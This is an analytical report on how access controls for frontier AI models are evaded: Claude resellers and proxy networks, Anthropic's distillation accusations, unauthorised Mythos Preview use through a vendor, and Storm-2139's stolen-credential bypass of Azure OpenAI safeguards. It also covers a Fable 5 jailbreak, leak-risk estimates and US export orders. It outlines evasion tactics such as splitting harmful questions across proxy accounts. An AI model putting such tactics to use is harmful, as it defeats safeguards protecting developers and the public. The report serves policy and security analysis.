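The audit ran from September to December 2025, and four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers wrote it up. It didn't cover any Claude model. The researchers chose services that appeared in academic code, and at one reseller they bought only versions labelled as coming from the official source, although it also sold versions labelled as degraded or of unknown origin. So the cheapest Claude sellers in Qian's account may be much worse than the audited services, or may only differ from them in other ways.

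### The distillation campaigns

Resellers also supply companies that want a model's answers in bulk. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and commercial proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some traffic went through Anthropic's own interface and some through other companies' cloud platforms.

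MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Any checks Anthropic applied to new accounts at the time evidently didn't delay a customer that already had a supply of accounts.

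Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, against Alibaba. In a letter to two senators, it wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reported that Anthropic believed the aim was to give Qwen the capabilities of Mythos Preview. That model's allow-list is short and very unlikely to have included thousands of fraudulent accounts, so Alibaba was more likely using other Claude models to catch up with Mythos.

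On 11 September Anthropic published a longer report, titled *Detecting and Countering Misuse of AI* according to the human rights group HRIC (2026). The new totals, as reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic指中国AI公司疑将军警内部信息发给美国AI*, were much higher.

| Anthropic's disclosure | Accused company | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Not stated | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
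| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | 5,380 in one network | Over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Not reported | Over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Not reported | Over 151 million |

According to the September report, Moonshot had also been sending its customers' requests to Claude. People who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model got Claude's answers, which Moonshot kept as training data. Anthropic says DeepSeek did much the same. The people affected included an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who unknowingly exposed internal code and working credentials to an American developer. The CISPA audit found the reverse, where customers paid for an American model and sometimes got a Chinese one.

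Anthropic is the source of every number in the table. It competes with all four companies and used the letter to ask Congress to penalise Chinese laboratories and tighten controls on chips. It says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence from internet addresses and details attached to the requests, and that other companies that had seen the same activity confirmed some of the attributions. It hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution or the totals.

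The accused companies have said little in public. Eastland reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, that Alibaba had no comment on the letter. Anthropic's February announcement included no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. The companies' silence isn't an admission, and Alibaba may have had legal reasons to say little, since it was already suing the US government over its listing as a military company.

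Other sources offer some support. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission, and in June 2026 it cut off users linked to Alibaba on similar suspicions. In September, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned of large-scale distillation by AI companies based in China. These sources can't all be counted as independent confirmation, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about distillation, and the agencies may have relied partly on what the companies told them.

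Team Cymru's evidence comes from outside the AI companies but is inconclusive. Team Cymru saw 17 relays send about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic's API and receive only 1.4 gigabytes back. Help Net Security reports that this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but the researchers couldn't read the prompts or answers. Programming tools often resend long files and the earlier conversation with each request, so ordinary software work could produce a similar ratio.

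### Why detection has to look across accounts

In the February case, each fraudulent account averaged about 670 exchanges with Claude (16 million ÷ 24,000). In the Alibaba case, the average was about 1,150 (28.8 million ÷ 25,000). That campaign lasted 45 days, so if every account was active throughout, each made about 26 requests a day, which a programmer could easily make in a morning.

A limit on each account's use would therefore have missed most of the campaign unless it was low enough to annoy ordinary customers. The accounts probably weren't all active throughout, since Anthropic was banning some of them. If a typical account lasted only ten days, it made about 115 requests a day, which is heavy use but not obviously suspicious for someone with an automated programming tool. A few accounts could also have been much busier than average, and those would be easier to catch.

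Reading requests one at a time doesn't help much either. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as a data analyst and show its complete reasoning, and thousands of honest customers might write something similar. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods or send requests at the same time. Anthropic says it has built tools to detect this coordination.

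Those tools work only on combined records, and Anthropic doesn't see the prompts that a network sends through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with cloud providers and other laboratories. An indicator such as a known bad internet address can help Amazon find accounts that Anthropic has already linked to a campaign. It helps less when neither company can recognise the campaign from its own share of the traffic.

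Distillation is also easier to detect than some more dangerous uses, because training a model takes many answers. Qian points out that an attacker could split a harmful question into innocent-looking parts and send them through several proxy accounts. That might take 50 requests, rather than the millions used for distillation. Mo Li's service shared a single account among dozens of people in a day, so the attacker's requests would be mixed with other people's homework and bug reports. If Anthropic banned the account, the attacker would lose access only until the operator assigned another.

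### What the number of detected accounts can't show

The 14 days of DeepSeek traffic in Anthropic's September 2026 report contain about 80 times as many exchanges as the whole campaign Anthropic described in February. DeepSeek may have increased its use of Claude that much. Anthropic may also have become better at recognising DeepSeek's accounts, or may have counted more kinds of traffic, since the September report includes customer requests that DeepSeek passed on.

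The invented figures below show why the totals alone can't distinguish between more abuse and better detection.

| Invented figures | Earlier period | Later period, better detection | Later period, more abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prohibited exchanges | 100 million | 100 million | 500 million |
| Share detected | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Detected exchanges | 5 million | 50 million | 50 million |
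| Undetected exchanges | 95 million | 50 million | 450 million |

Anthropic would report the same tenfold increase in both later periods, even though undetected traffic nearly halves in one and more than quadruples in the other.

The two Alibaba figures show that this is a practical problem. Anthropic's letter covered 22 April to 5 June, and its September report covered May to July. At most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges in the report can also be in the letter. The other 122 million or more either took place after 5 June, in which case publicly accusing Alibaba didn't stop it, or hadn't been counted when Anthropic wrote the letter, in which case the attack it called the "largest known" was several times larger than it thought.

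Even the number of accounts can be hard to interpret. AFP reports in 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic示警各國政府 中國大陸、伊朗濫用AI監控少數族裔和異議人士* that Moonshot's 5,380 accounts relayed nearly 300,000 customer requests in ten days, about six per account per day. If the same accounts had carried all 23 million exchanges between May and July, they would have averaged about 46 a day each. Other accounts may have carried most of that traffic, or one request may have produced several exchanges.

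Revenue is a closer guide to the share of total use. Anthropic earned 5% to 7% of its revenue from customers it later found in breach of its rules. Their share of Claude's use was probably higher, because resellers favour free credits and flat-rate plans, which bring in little money per request.

Two organisations could in principle produce a better estimate of the number of relays by searching separately and comparing their lists. Suppose Team Cymru lists 80,000 relays, Anthropic lists 20,000, and 8,000 appear on both lists. Team Cymru has then found 40% of the relays Anthropic knows about. If it found the same share of all relays, there are about 200,000 in total (80,000 ÷ 0.4). This estimate would probably be too low, because both organisations would tend to find the same large and careless operators. Team Cymru has already given the addresses it found to the affected AI providers, so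 they could make this comparison now if they kept their own earlier lists separate.

### China's action against relay platforms

The Chinese government can arrest people who resell access in Shanghai, but Anthropic can't. For several years the government used that power sparingly. Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China and local authorities punished several website operators in the first half of 2024 for offering ChatGPT. But Qian found in 2025 that sellers on Taobao were openly offering Claude, and concluded that the state didn't much care about American models other than ChatGPT.

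Enforcement became stricter in 2026. In May, a Shanghai operator announced online that police had held them for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models. The operator, who was out on bail, expected to be convicted and said there was no money left to refund customers. China Newsweek reports that some other operators hurriedly closed their services after hearing the news.

On 8 June China's Ministry of State Security warned that some relay services sold customers' data to model companies, passed off weak models as better ones or installed malicious software. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) adds that the ministry was concerned about unauthorised transfers of data abroad. These practices harm Chinese users or weaken China's control over data. The ministry wasn't trying to enforce Anthropic's terms, although its warning may have had that effect.

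*清查AI中转站* (2026), an opinion piece by Tian Chang in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that by August Chinese authorities were inspecting platforms that offered models such as GPT and Claude. Tian linked the inspections to an existing campaign by the Cyberspace Administration and expected access through these platforms to shrink quickly. Small developers, in Tian's view, would then have to switch to Chinese models, arrange lawful access through a foreign company or spend more on compliance. The piece gives no figures for platforms closed or people detained.

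The trade continued until at least the end of that month. Over eight days in late August, Team Cymru saw Chinese and Hong Kong addresses upload about 14 terabytes to one cluster of relays. Team Cymru published no comparable measurement from before the inspections began, so it's unclear whether they had reduced the total. Operators who serve a few hundred people from servers abroad are also harder to inspect than a platform that advertises on Chinese video apps.

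Larger operators may try to make their businesses legal. One of them, Tang Ke, told China Newsweek that his wholesale supplier now accepted only resellers with a Chinese internet business licence, which requires a registered company and at least 1 million yuan (about $140,000) in capital. Tang was building a new platform where he expected to sell officially authorised models at higher prices. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI supports customers in mainland China, so a Chinese licence alone wouldn't entitle him to sell Claude or GPT there.

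## Do limited releases reach only the customers they name?

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that outsiders were using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it as an invitation-only model. Most of the defenders Anthropic wanted to help had no access. A model with 50 approved customers should be much easier to contain than the models resellers mostly trade in, because the developer can get to know each customer, whereas anyone in a supported country can buy the resold models.

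### Who is on the list

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names the 11 outside launch partners but not the 40 or more other organisations that got access in April. SecurityWeek noted that the company didn't list the 150 or so it added in June either. Anthropic has therefore named about one in 18 of the organisations it invited.

Some of the others have named themselves. SecurityWeek found announcements from Dragos, Tenable, BT, Hitachi and several more. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, added Samsung and NATO. Anthropic may have a good reason for keeping the list private, since an attacker could use it to choose whose staff to target. But without the list, outsiders who hear that a company is using Mythos often can't tell whether Anthropic approved it.

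The table covers the main gated releases of 2026. Dashes mark details that are undisclosed or unclear.

| Release | Stated limit | Organisations admitted | Platforms | Time to wider release | Reported breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Invited partners | About 50, then about 200 announced by 2 June | Anthropic, Bedrock, Google Cloud, Foundry | 63 days to the public Fable 5; 182 days to open applications for Mythos models | Unauthorised use from launch day |
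| Mythos 5, 9 June | Invited partners; from late June, organisations the US government had cleared | More than 100 in the US in late June | Anthropic, Bedrock, Foundry | Fable 5 came out the same day; 119 days to open applications | Unconfirmed suspicion of Chinese access |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Customers the US government had approved | — | — | General model by August | — |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Selected organisations | — | OpenAI, Bedrock, Foundry, later Google Cloud | 5 days to general availability on Bedrock | — |
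| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Restricted initial access | — | — | — | — |

Even Anthropic's figures need careful reading. The 200 is the number of partners it announced, and the 150 newcomers had to meet its security requirements before they could use the model. The lower figure for Mythos 5, from The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026), counts the American companies and institutions that regained access after a government order interrupted it. It doesn't mean that Anthropic removed half its partners for bad behaviour.

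Anthropic's counts also stop in June. In September the company said that Mythos 5.1 was limited to "a small set of vetted organizations", and its November page for Mythos 5.2 gives no number. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company as inviting applications from organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research. That is a large group, so Mythos 5.2 may have many more customers than Mythos 5 had.

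How long a wider release took depends on what counts as wider. Anyone could use Fable 5, the version with stricter safeguards, 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Security teams that needed the functions those safeguards blocked had to wait until October unless they had an invitation. In June, Anthropic promised in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that a broader programme would come "soon", but it told Axios that it had no clear timeline (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Applications for Mythos models opened almost four months later.

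The limited release of GPT-6 Astra was much shorter, lasting five days. That is enough time to find faults in a new service, but hardly enough for a defender to search a large codebase and repair it. OpenAI kept Astra's most dangerous cyber functions restricted after the general release.

### How many people one organisation can stand for

An organisation on an allow-list may have one person using the model or several hundred. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview through the approved companies. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes him as saying that a leak "was bound to happen". Lindner gave no count, but his estimate is plausible. If 50 organisations each gave the model to 40 people, 2,000 people would have access, and a company the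 size of Microsoft could easily find 40 engineers with a use for it.

Anthropic has since moved the invited partners into a tier that limits each organisation to 25 approved users, so 200 partners could have 5,000 users in total. That limit is sensible, but the total is still 25 times the number in the announcements.

Users also needn't be in the country where their organisation is headquartered. Park (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs* that the June approval covered the approved organisations' non-American staff. An American bank with a security team in Poland would count as one US organisation, even if every person who used the model was Polish.

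Contractors extend a limited release's reach further. An approved company may hire consultants who work on its systems with its credentials, and those consultants may have subcontractors. An approved consultancy may also use the model on other organisations' systems, as a Booz Allen analyst did with Mythos Preview. In both cases, the model's findings pass through at least two organisations, although the allow-list names only one.

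A customer count also leaves out people who can reach the model without being customers, such as the developer's own employees and workers at the outside firms it hires to help build and test models. The people who used Mythos Preview without permission got in through one of these firms.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since 7 April. Its report relied on documents and one anonymous source familiar with the matter. The group also showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). This is fairly strong evidence that the group could use the model.

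One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some legitimate access to Anthropic's systems. The group combined this access with information leaked earlier from Mercor, an AI training start-up, to find the model. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the breach more to the contractor's credentials, while The Next Web emphasises the group's familiarity with Anthropic's systems. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the techniques as ordinary and well known. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone copied the model's weights.

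Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems. Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*, drawing on AFP, adds that outside vendors used the environment for development and that it was separate from the systems for paying customers. AFP also counted this as Anthropic's third internal security issue in a month.

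If that description is right, the group got in through access that Anthropic had given to a supplier, not through a failure of the customer allow-list. Neither perfect vetting of every Glasswing partner nor Amazon's checks on Bedrock accounts would have kept the group out. Supplier access is easy to overlook when a company describes its precautions in terms of which customers it selects.

The group said it was curious about unreleased models and didn't want to do damage. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's statement that the users avoided cybersecurity tasks, and The Decoder mentions that they built simple websites. This account may well be true, but it comes from the users themselves, who had the most to lose by admitting anything worse. Anthropic could check it only if the vendor environment kept complete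 records, and the company hasn't said whether those records exist.

The source also told Bloomberg that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the problem began before the launch of Mythos Preview or extended beyond that model. Anthropic's statement mentioned only Mythos.

It is unclear how the group went unnoticed for so long. Anthropic's statement refers to "a report", which suggests that the company learned of the access from Bloomberg, though it may have had earlier suspicions. A filter for cyberattacks would not stop requests to build a website. To catch someone making such requests, Anthropic would have had to recognize that the user was unauthorized from something other than the requests themselves. A more dangerous intruder could have started with similarly ordinary requests to test whether anyone was watching.

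Little information is available about how the investigation ended. Two days after Bloomberg's report, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. AI Pulse's *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (2026), a June summary of an article in The Verge, says the group had access for two weeks before losing it. Bloomberg's report also came two weeks after the launch, so Anthropic may have closed the route as soon as it learned of the access. None of these accounts names the vendor or establishes whether anyone else found the same route.

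Lindner went further, telling Fortune that if a random online forum could get in, China had already done so. That doesn't follow, since a route open to a contractor's friends wasn't necessarily known to a foreign intelligence service. Lindner also works for a company that sells security products. Still, people other than those who contacted a journalist may also have got in.

In June, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti didn't know which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House had found out. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the restrictions with the company.

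It is also unclear what the suspected breach involved. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Semafor reported that the US government suspected the group of using a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that Amazon had discovered. That jailbreak worked on Fable 5, which was on sale to the public. If the group did nothing more than use it, Fable's safeguards failed, but this doesn't show that anyone got past the customer list for Mythos. The claim comes from one unnamed source and no evidence has been published, so it shouldn't count as a second breach.

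### Stolen accounts and the Storm-2139 case

An intruder can also take over the account of a customer who passed every check. In a lawsuit filed in Virginia in December 2024, Microsoft alleged that a group it calls Storm-2139 had done this. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

According to Microsoft, members of the group collected customers' login credentials that had been exposed publicly online. They used these to enter accounts on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and bypassed its safeguards. They then sold access to others, along with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented.

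These are allegations by Microsoft, the plaintiff, which would rather emphasise the criminals' skill than any weakness in its own monitoring. Still, they describe a different problem from the reseller proxies that open accounts under false names. The account holders in this case were customers with real identities and businesses, so stricter vetting would still have admitted them.

OpenAI's security keys and Anthropic's rule against API keys in its Red Team tier would make this kind of theft harder. The Storm-2139 case involved widely available services, so it isn't evidence of how often thieves take over accounts on a short allow-list, where there are fewer accounts to steal but each is worth more.

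### How the chance of a leak grows with the list

Lindner's remark that more customers make a leak more likely can be quantified. If each of n approved organisations independently has the same chance, p, of letting an outsider use the model during the restricted period, then each avoids a leak with probability 1 − p, and all n avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

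| Invented chance of a leak per organisation | 50 organisations | 150 organisations | 200 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 14% | 18% |
| 1% | 39% | 78% | 87% |
| 5% | 92% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If each organisation has a 1% chance of a leak, expanding the list from 50 to 150 raises the chance of at least one leak from 39% to 78%. But if the risk at each organisation fell to 0.1%, a leak would be less likely with 150 organisations than with 50 at the original risk. This gives some support to Anthropic's decision to require security standards of the 150 partners it added in June. Nobody has published an estimate of the actual risk at each organisation, and one known breach isn't enough to calculate it.

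Real organisations differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose that 190 of the 200 have a 0.1% chance of a leak and the other ten have a 10% chance, perhaps because they rely on many contractors. The chance of at least one leak is then about 71%. Dropping the ten risky organisations lowers that chance to about 17%, while dropping the other 190 only lowers it to 65%. Most of the risk in this example comes from 5% of the list, so the developer should identify those ten before worrying about the total number of organisations.

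The risks aren't independent either. Several approved companies may use the same contractor or password manager, so one break-in could expose them all. In an extreme case, if 50 companies depended entirely on one supplier with a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of any leak would be 1%, far below the 39% in the table. But that leak would expose 50 accounts, and the developer might have to suspend all of them to be sure of stopping it. News of one successful method can also prompt others to try it elsewhere, which makes further leaks more likely.

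Another weakness of the formula is that its n counts only approved customers. In the Mythos Preview case, the outsiders got in through one of the developer's vendors. A fuller count would include the firms that build and test the model, and those with access to the cloud platforms' systems. The chance of a leak also differs from the chance of an attack, because a leak through a hosted account does limited damage if the developer notices it soon.

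### Defenders who couldn't get in

A shorter customer list keeps out more defenders as well as more intruders. Anthropic has acknowledged that its initial group of partners underrepresented the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware industries. It added organisations from those industries in June, eight weeks after the launch. The delay was only partly Anthropic's choice. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that White House officials opposed an earlier plan to add about 70 organisations.

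Because Anthropic favoured partners whose software is widely used, a hospital without access to Mythos can still benefit when it installs a supplier's update. Such updates help less with flaws that arise from how an organisation connects its systems. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic says that reviewing services one by one tends to miss flaws that appear only when the services are linked, and that several minor weaknesses can combine into a serious one. A supplier can't find these flaws in its own code, so a small hospital with an unusual network needs someone to examine that network.

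Outsiders also depended on the partners to share the flaws they found. According to *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026), non-disclosure agreements had prevented participants from sharing information about critical flaws. Anthropic announced exceptions in May, after Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the company. His office credits his letter for the change, though it has an interest in doing so. Some secrecy is necessary before a flaw is fixed, because a warning to defenders may also reach attackers. But an agreement that kept a partner from warning the owner of vulnerable software would have defeated much of the purpose of giving the partner the model.

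At the launch, Anthropic set aside $4 million for open-source security organisations and let open-source maintainers apply for access. In August it announced grants for projects that patch flaws in widely used software or automate that work, starting with a few large grants. Maintainers with neither a grant nor access could still receive flaw reports from partners who had scanned their projects. Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck, so a volunteer maintainer may need help handling those reports more than a model that produces more of them.

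Organisations outside the United States were less likely to get early access. All 11 named launch partners have American headquarters, and the only bank among them is JPMorganChase. The June expansion covered more than 15 countries, and Anthropic said it intended to expand access much further. The US order disrupted this expansion days later. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that Dragos and Cisco kept their access to Mythos Preview while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost it. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for American organisations later that month. A European bank that had waited two months for an invitation could therefore have had the model for only days.

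US agencies also had trouble getting access. A congressional aide who attended a briefing on Mythos told CyberScoop that federal agencies, including the government's civilian cyber defenders, urgently needed to be able to use such models responsibly. Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in AWS GovCloud on 30 November, 237 days after it launched Mythos Preview. Teams whose rules confined them to GovCloud had to wait until then, though some agencies may have used Mythos by other routes.

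### What happens after a researcher gets approval

Academics may have difficulty using a model even after a developer has approved them. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines this through the public terms of programmes that give researchers AI models, credits or computing power. Lavinda collected 15 programmes on 19 September 2026 and included ten: six from AI developers, one from a public agency, and three from universities or a consortium. Most offer ordinary models, so the study does not survey who received Mythos.

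Lavinda coded the same documents in two AI-assisted reviews, each done without access to the other's results. She expected to find many hidden conditions that only a researcher's institution could meet. Both reviews found just three across all ten programmes, and she reports that her hypothesis failed. The terms gave much less information about what happens after an application succeeds.

| Finding in the public terms | First review | Second review |
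|---|---|---|
| The programme states who is eligible | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| It excludes some types of institution | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| It doesn't say how long access lasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| It reports no measure of use or results | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| It doesn't say who is liable | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| It doesn't establish that a researcher can start work without further action by the institution | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

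Most of the last row reflects uncertainty rather than definite obstacles. The first review found one definite obstacle, one possible obstacle and six unclear cases. The second found no definite obstacles, five possible ones and four unclear cases. Agreement between the reviews on this question was low (Cohen's kappa was 0.275, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The findings on duration and eligible institutions are much firmer, because the reviews agreed on every programme.

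Of the programs in the study, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is most like a gated release, since biologists now use it to apply for Mythos 5.2. Standard approval lasts a year, and approval for high-risk work lasts about six months. According to one review, an approved researcher might need further action from their institution; the other review was inconclusive on this point. If a university takes three months to review the tool, a researcher doing high-risk work could lose about half of their approval period.

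Lavinda also followed one case in which she was the lead researcher. She had received a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team at a US university. The university's policy required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI products, so she asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data. The system created a ticket, but eighteen days later she had received no decision or request for more information. The university still hadn't replied when she published the study.

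The case shows that a developer can count 25 seats as awarded while the students they were meant for can't use them. One unanswered ticket can't show how common such delays are, and 18 days isn't especially long for a university. Lavinda doesn't claim that the university refused or that anyone acted improperly. She took part in the events she describes and has access through one of the programmes she studied, though she declares no financial interest and says the provider had no role in the research.

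The number of approved organisations in a gated release understates how many people could reach the model at a large company, and it may overstate how many researchers are using it at a university. Lavinda proposes that programmes publish the share of awards that anyone uses, the time until first use, and whether the work is still active after a fixed period such as 90 days. Anthropic says that every initial Glasswing partner began using Mythos Preview at large scale within weeks. Those partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, which, unlike most small hospitals and colleges, have lawyers and security staff to approve a new tool quickly.

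## What happened when the US government ordered access limits?

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly chose who could use their models. That month the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and asked OpenAI to begin its next release with a few approved customers. Anthropic obeyed within hours, but also shut out its American customers.

### A voluntary review, then an order

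On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified benchmark to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the first outside users. This period comes before release to "other trusted partners", so the public could wait considerably longer, although news reports often described the 30 days as a wait before public release.

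The order barred officials from using this scheme to justify a compulsory licence for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law instead.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban also covered the company's foreign employees. By midnight, Anthropic had switched both models off for all users worldwide, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

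Lutnick acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. Accounts differ on what happened before the letter. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds after reading Amazon's report.

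The table shows who could use the models over the following weeks.

| Model | 9–12 June | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The public | No customers | No customers | The public, from 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Selected partners | No customers | More than 100 US organisations | US organisations, with talks under way about other partners |
| GPT-5.6 | Not yet released | Not yet released | About 20 approved customers | The public, from 9 July |

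### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Account credentials and IP addresses don't reveal a user's nationality, and most customers have never had to provide it.

Suppose an accounting firm in Chicago has 500 employees, 60 of them foreign citizens without permanent residence. All 500 use an internal tool that sends requests to Fable 5 with a single API key. The order bars the 60 foreign citizens from using the model, but Anthropic sees only one American customer.

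Some employees may not know that they are using the model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents can pass requests to the model. A foreign contractor who clicks a button in one of those products might put the customer in breach.

Collecting passports wouldn't have solved the problem either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States. A French engineer with permanent residence could therefore use Fable 5 but a French colleague on a temporary visa couldn't, and their passports wouldn't show the difference. Anthropic's existing photo ID checks confirmed only customers' identities.

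The number of users also made errors unavoidable. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If, hypothetically, 50 million users were foreign and a check stopped 99.9% of them, 50,000 would still get in. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic would have risked them even with a very good check.

With more notice, Anthropic might have managed a narrower restriction, for example by asking business customers to certify which staff were eligible. It may also have had less incentive to look for a compromise. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that the shutdown may have served a political purpose too. American companies that lost the model had a reason to complain to Washington, which they wouldn't have had if only foreigners had lost it. Still, the technical difficulty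 was real, and the order took effect immediately.

Anthropic cut off access worldwide in one evening through its servers, but it had no way to tell eligible users from ineligible ones. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, as with goods that officials can trace by serial number. This is a good argument about open-weight models, but hosted models do have a chokepoint in the provider's servers.

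The order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so some partners kept access to the older Mythos Preview, the model that had first alarmed officials.

### From nationality to a list of organisations

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 at more than 100 American companies and agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his letter, which also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Access now depended on a user's employer, so even an American citizen could not use the model at an unlisted bank. Commerce had in effect replaced a rule based on citizenship with an allow-list, which Anthropic had been running since April and knew how to enforce.

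The list of employers was a weaker safeguard against foreign intelligence services than the original order would have been if it had been workable, because Commerce now had to trust each organisation to vet its own staff.

OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models the same day. Quartz (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked it to stagger the release. About 20 customers, which OpenAI didn't name, got access, and some could use the models through Amazon Bedrock.

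Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. But The Information reported that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". That is much closer control than the public announcement describes, and Altman had less reason to soften his account for employees.

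OpenAI received a request, not an order with penalties attached like Anthropic's. Anthropic's shutdown two weeks earlier probably made the request harder to refuse, but it wasn't the only reason OpenAI cooperated. According to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), a source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before the shutdown.

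The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests on GPT-5.6 before the government agreed to a wide launch, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from July. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) quotes Altman describing a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the weeks before the launch. OpenAI expanded the preview worldwide just before releasing the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

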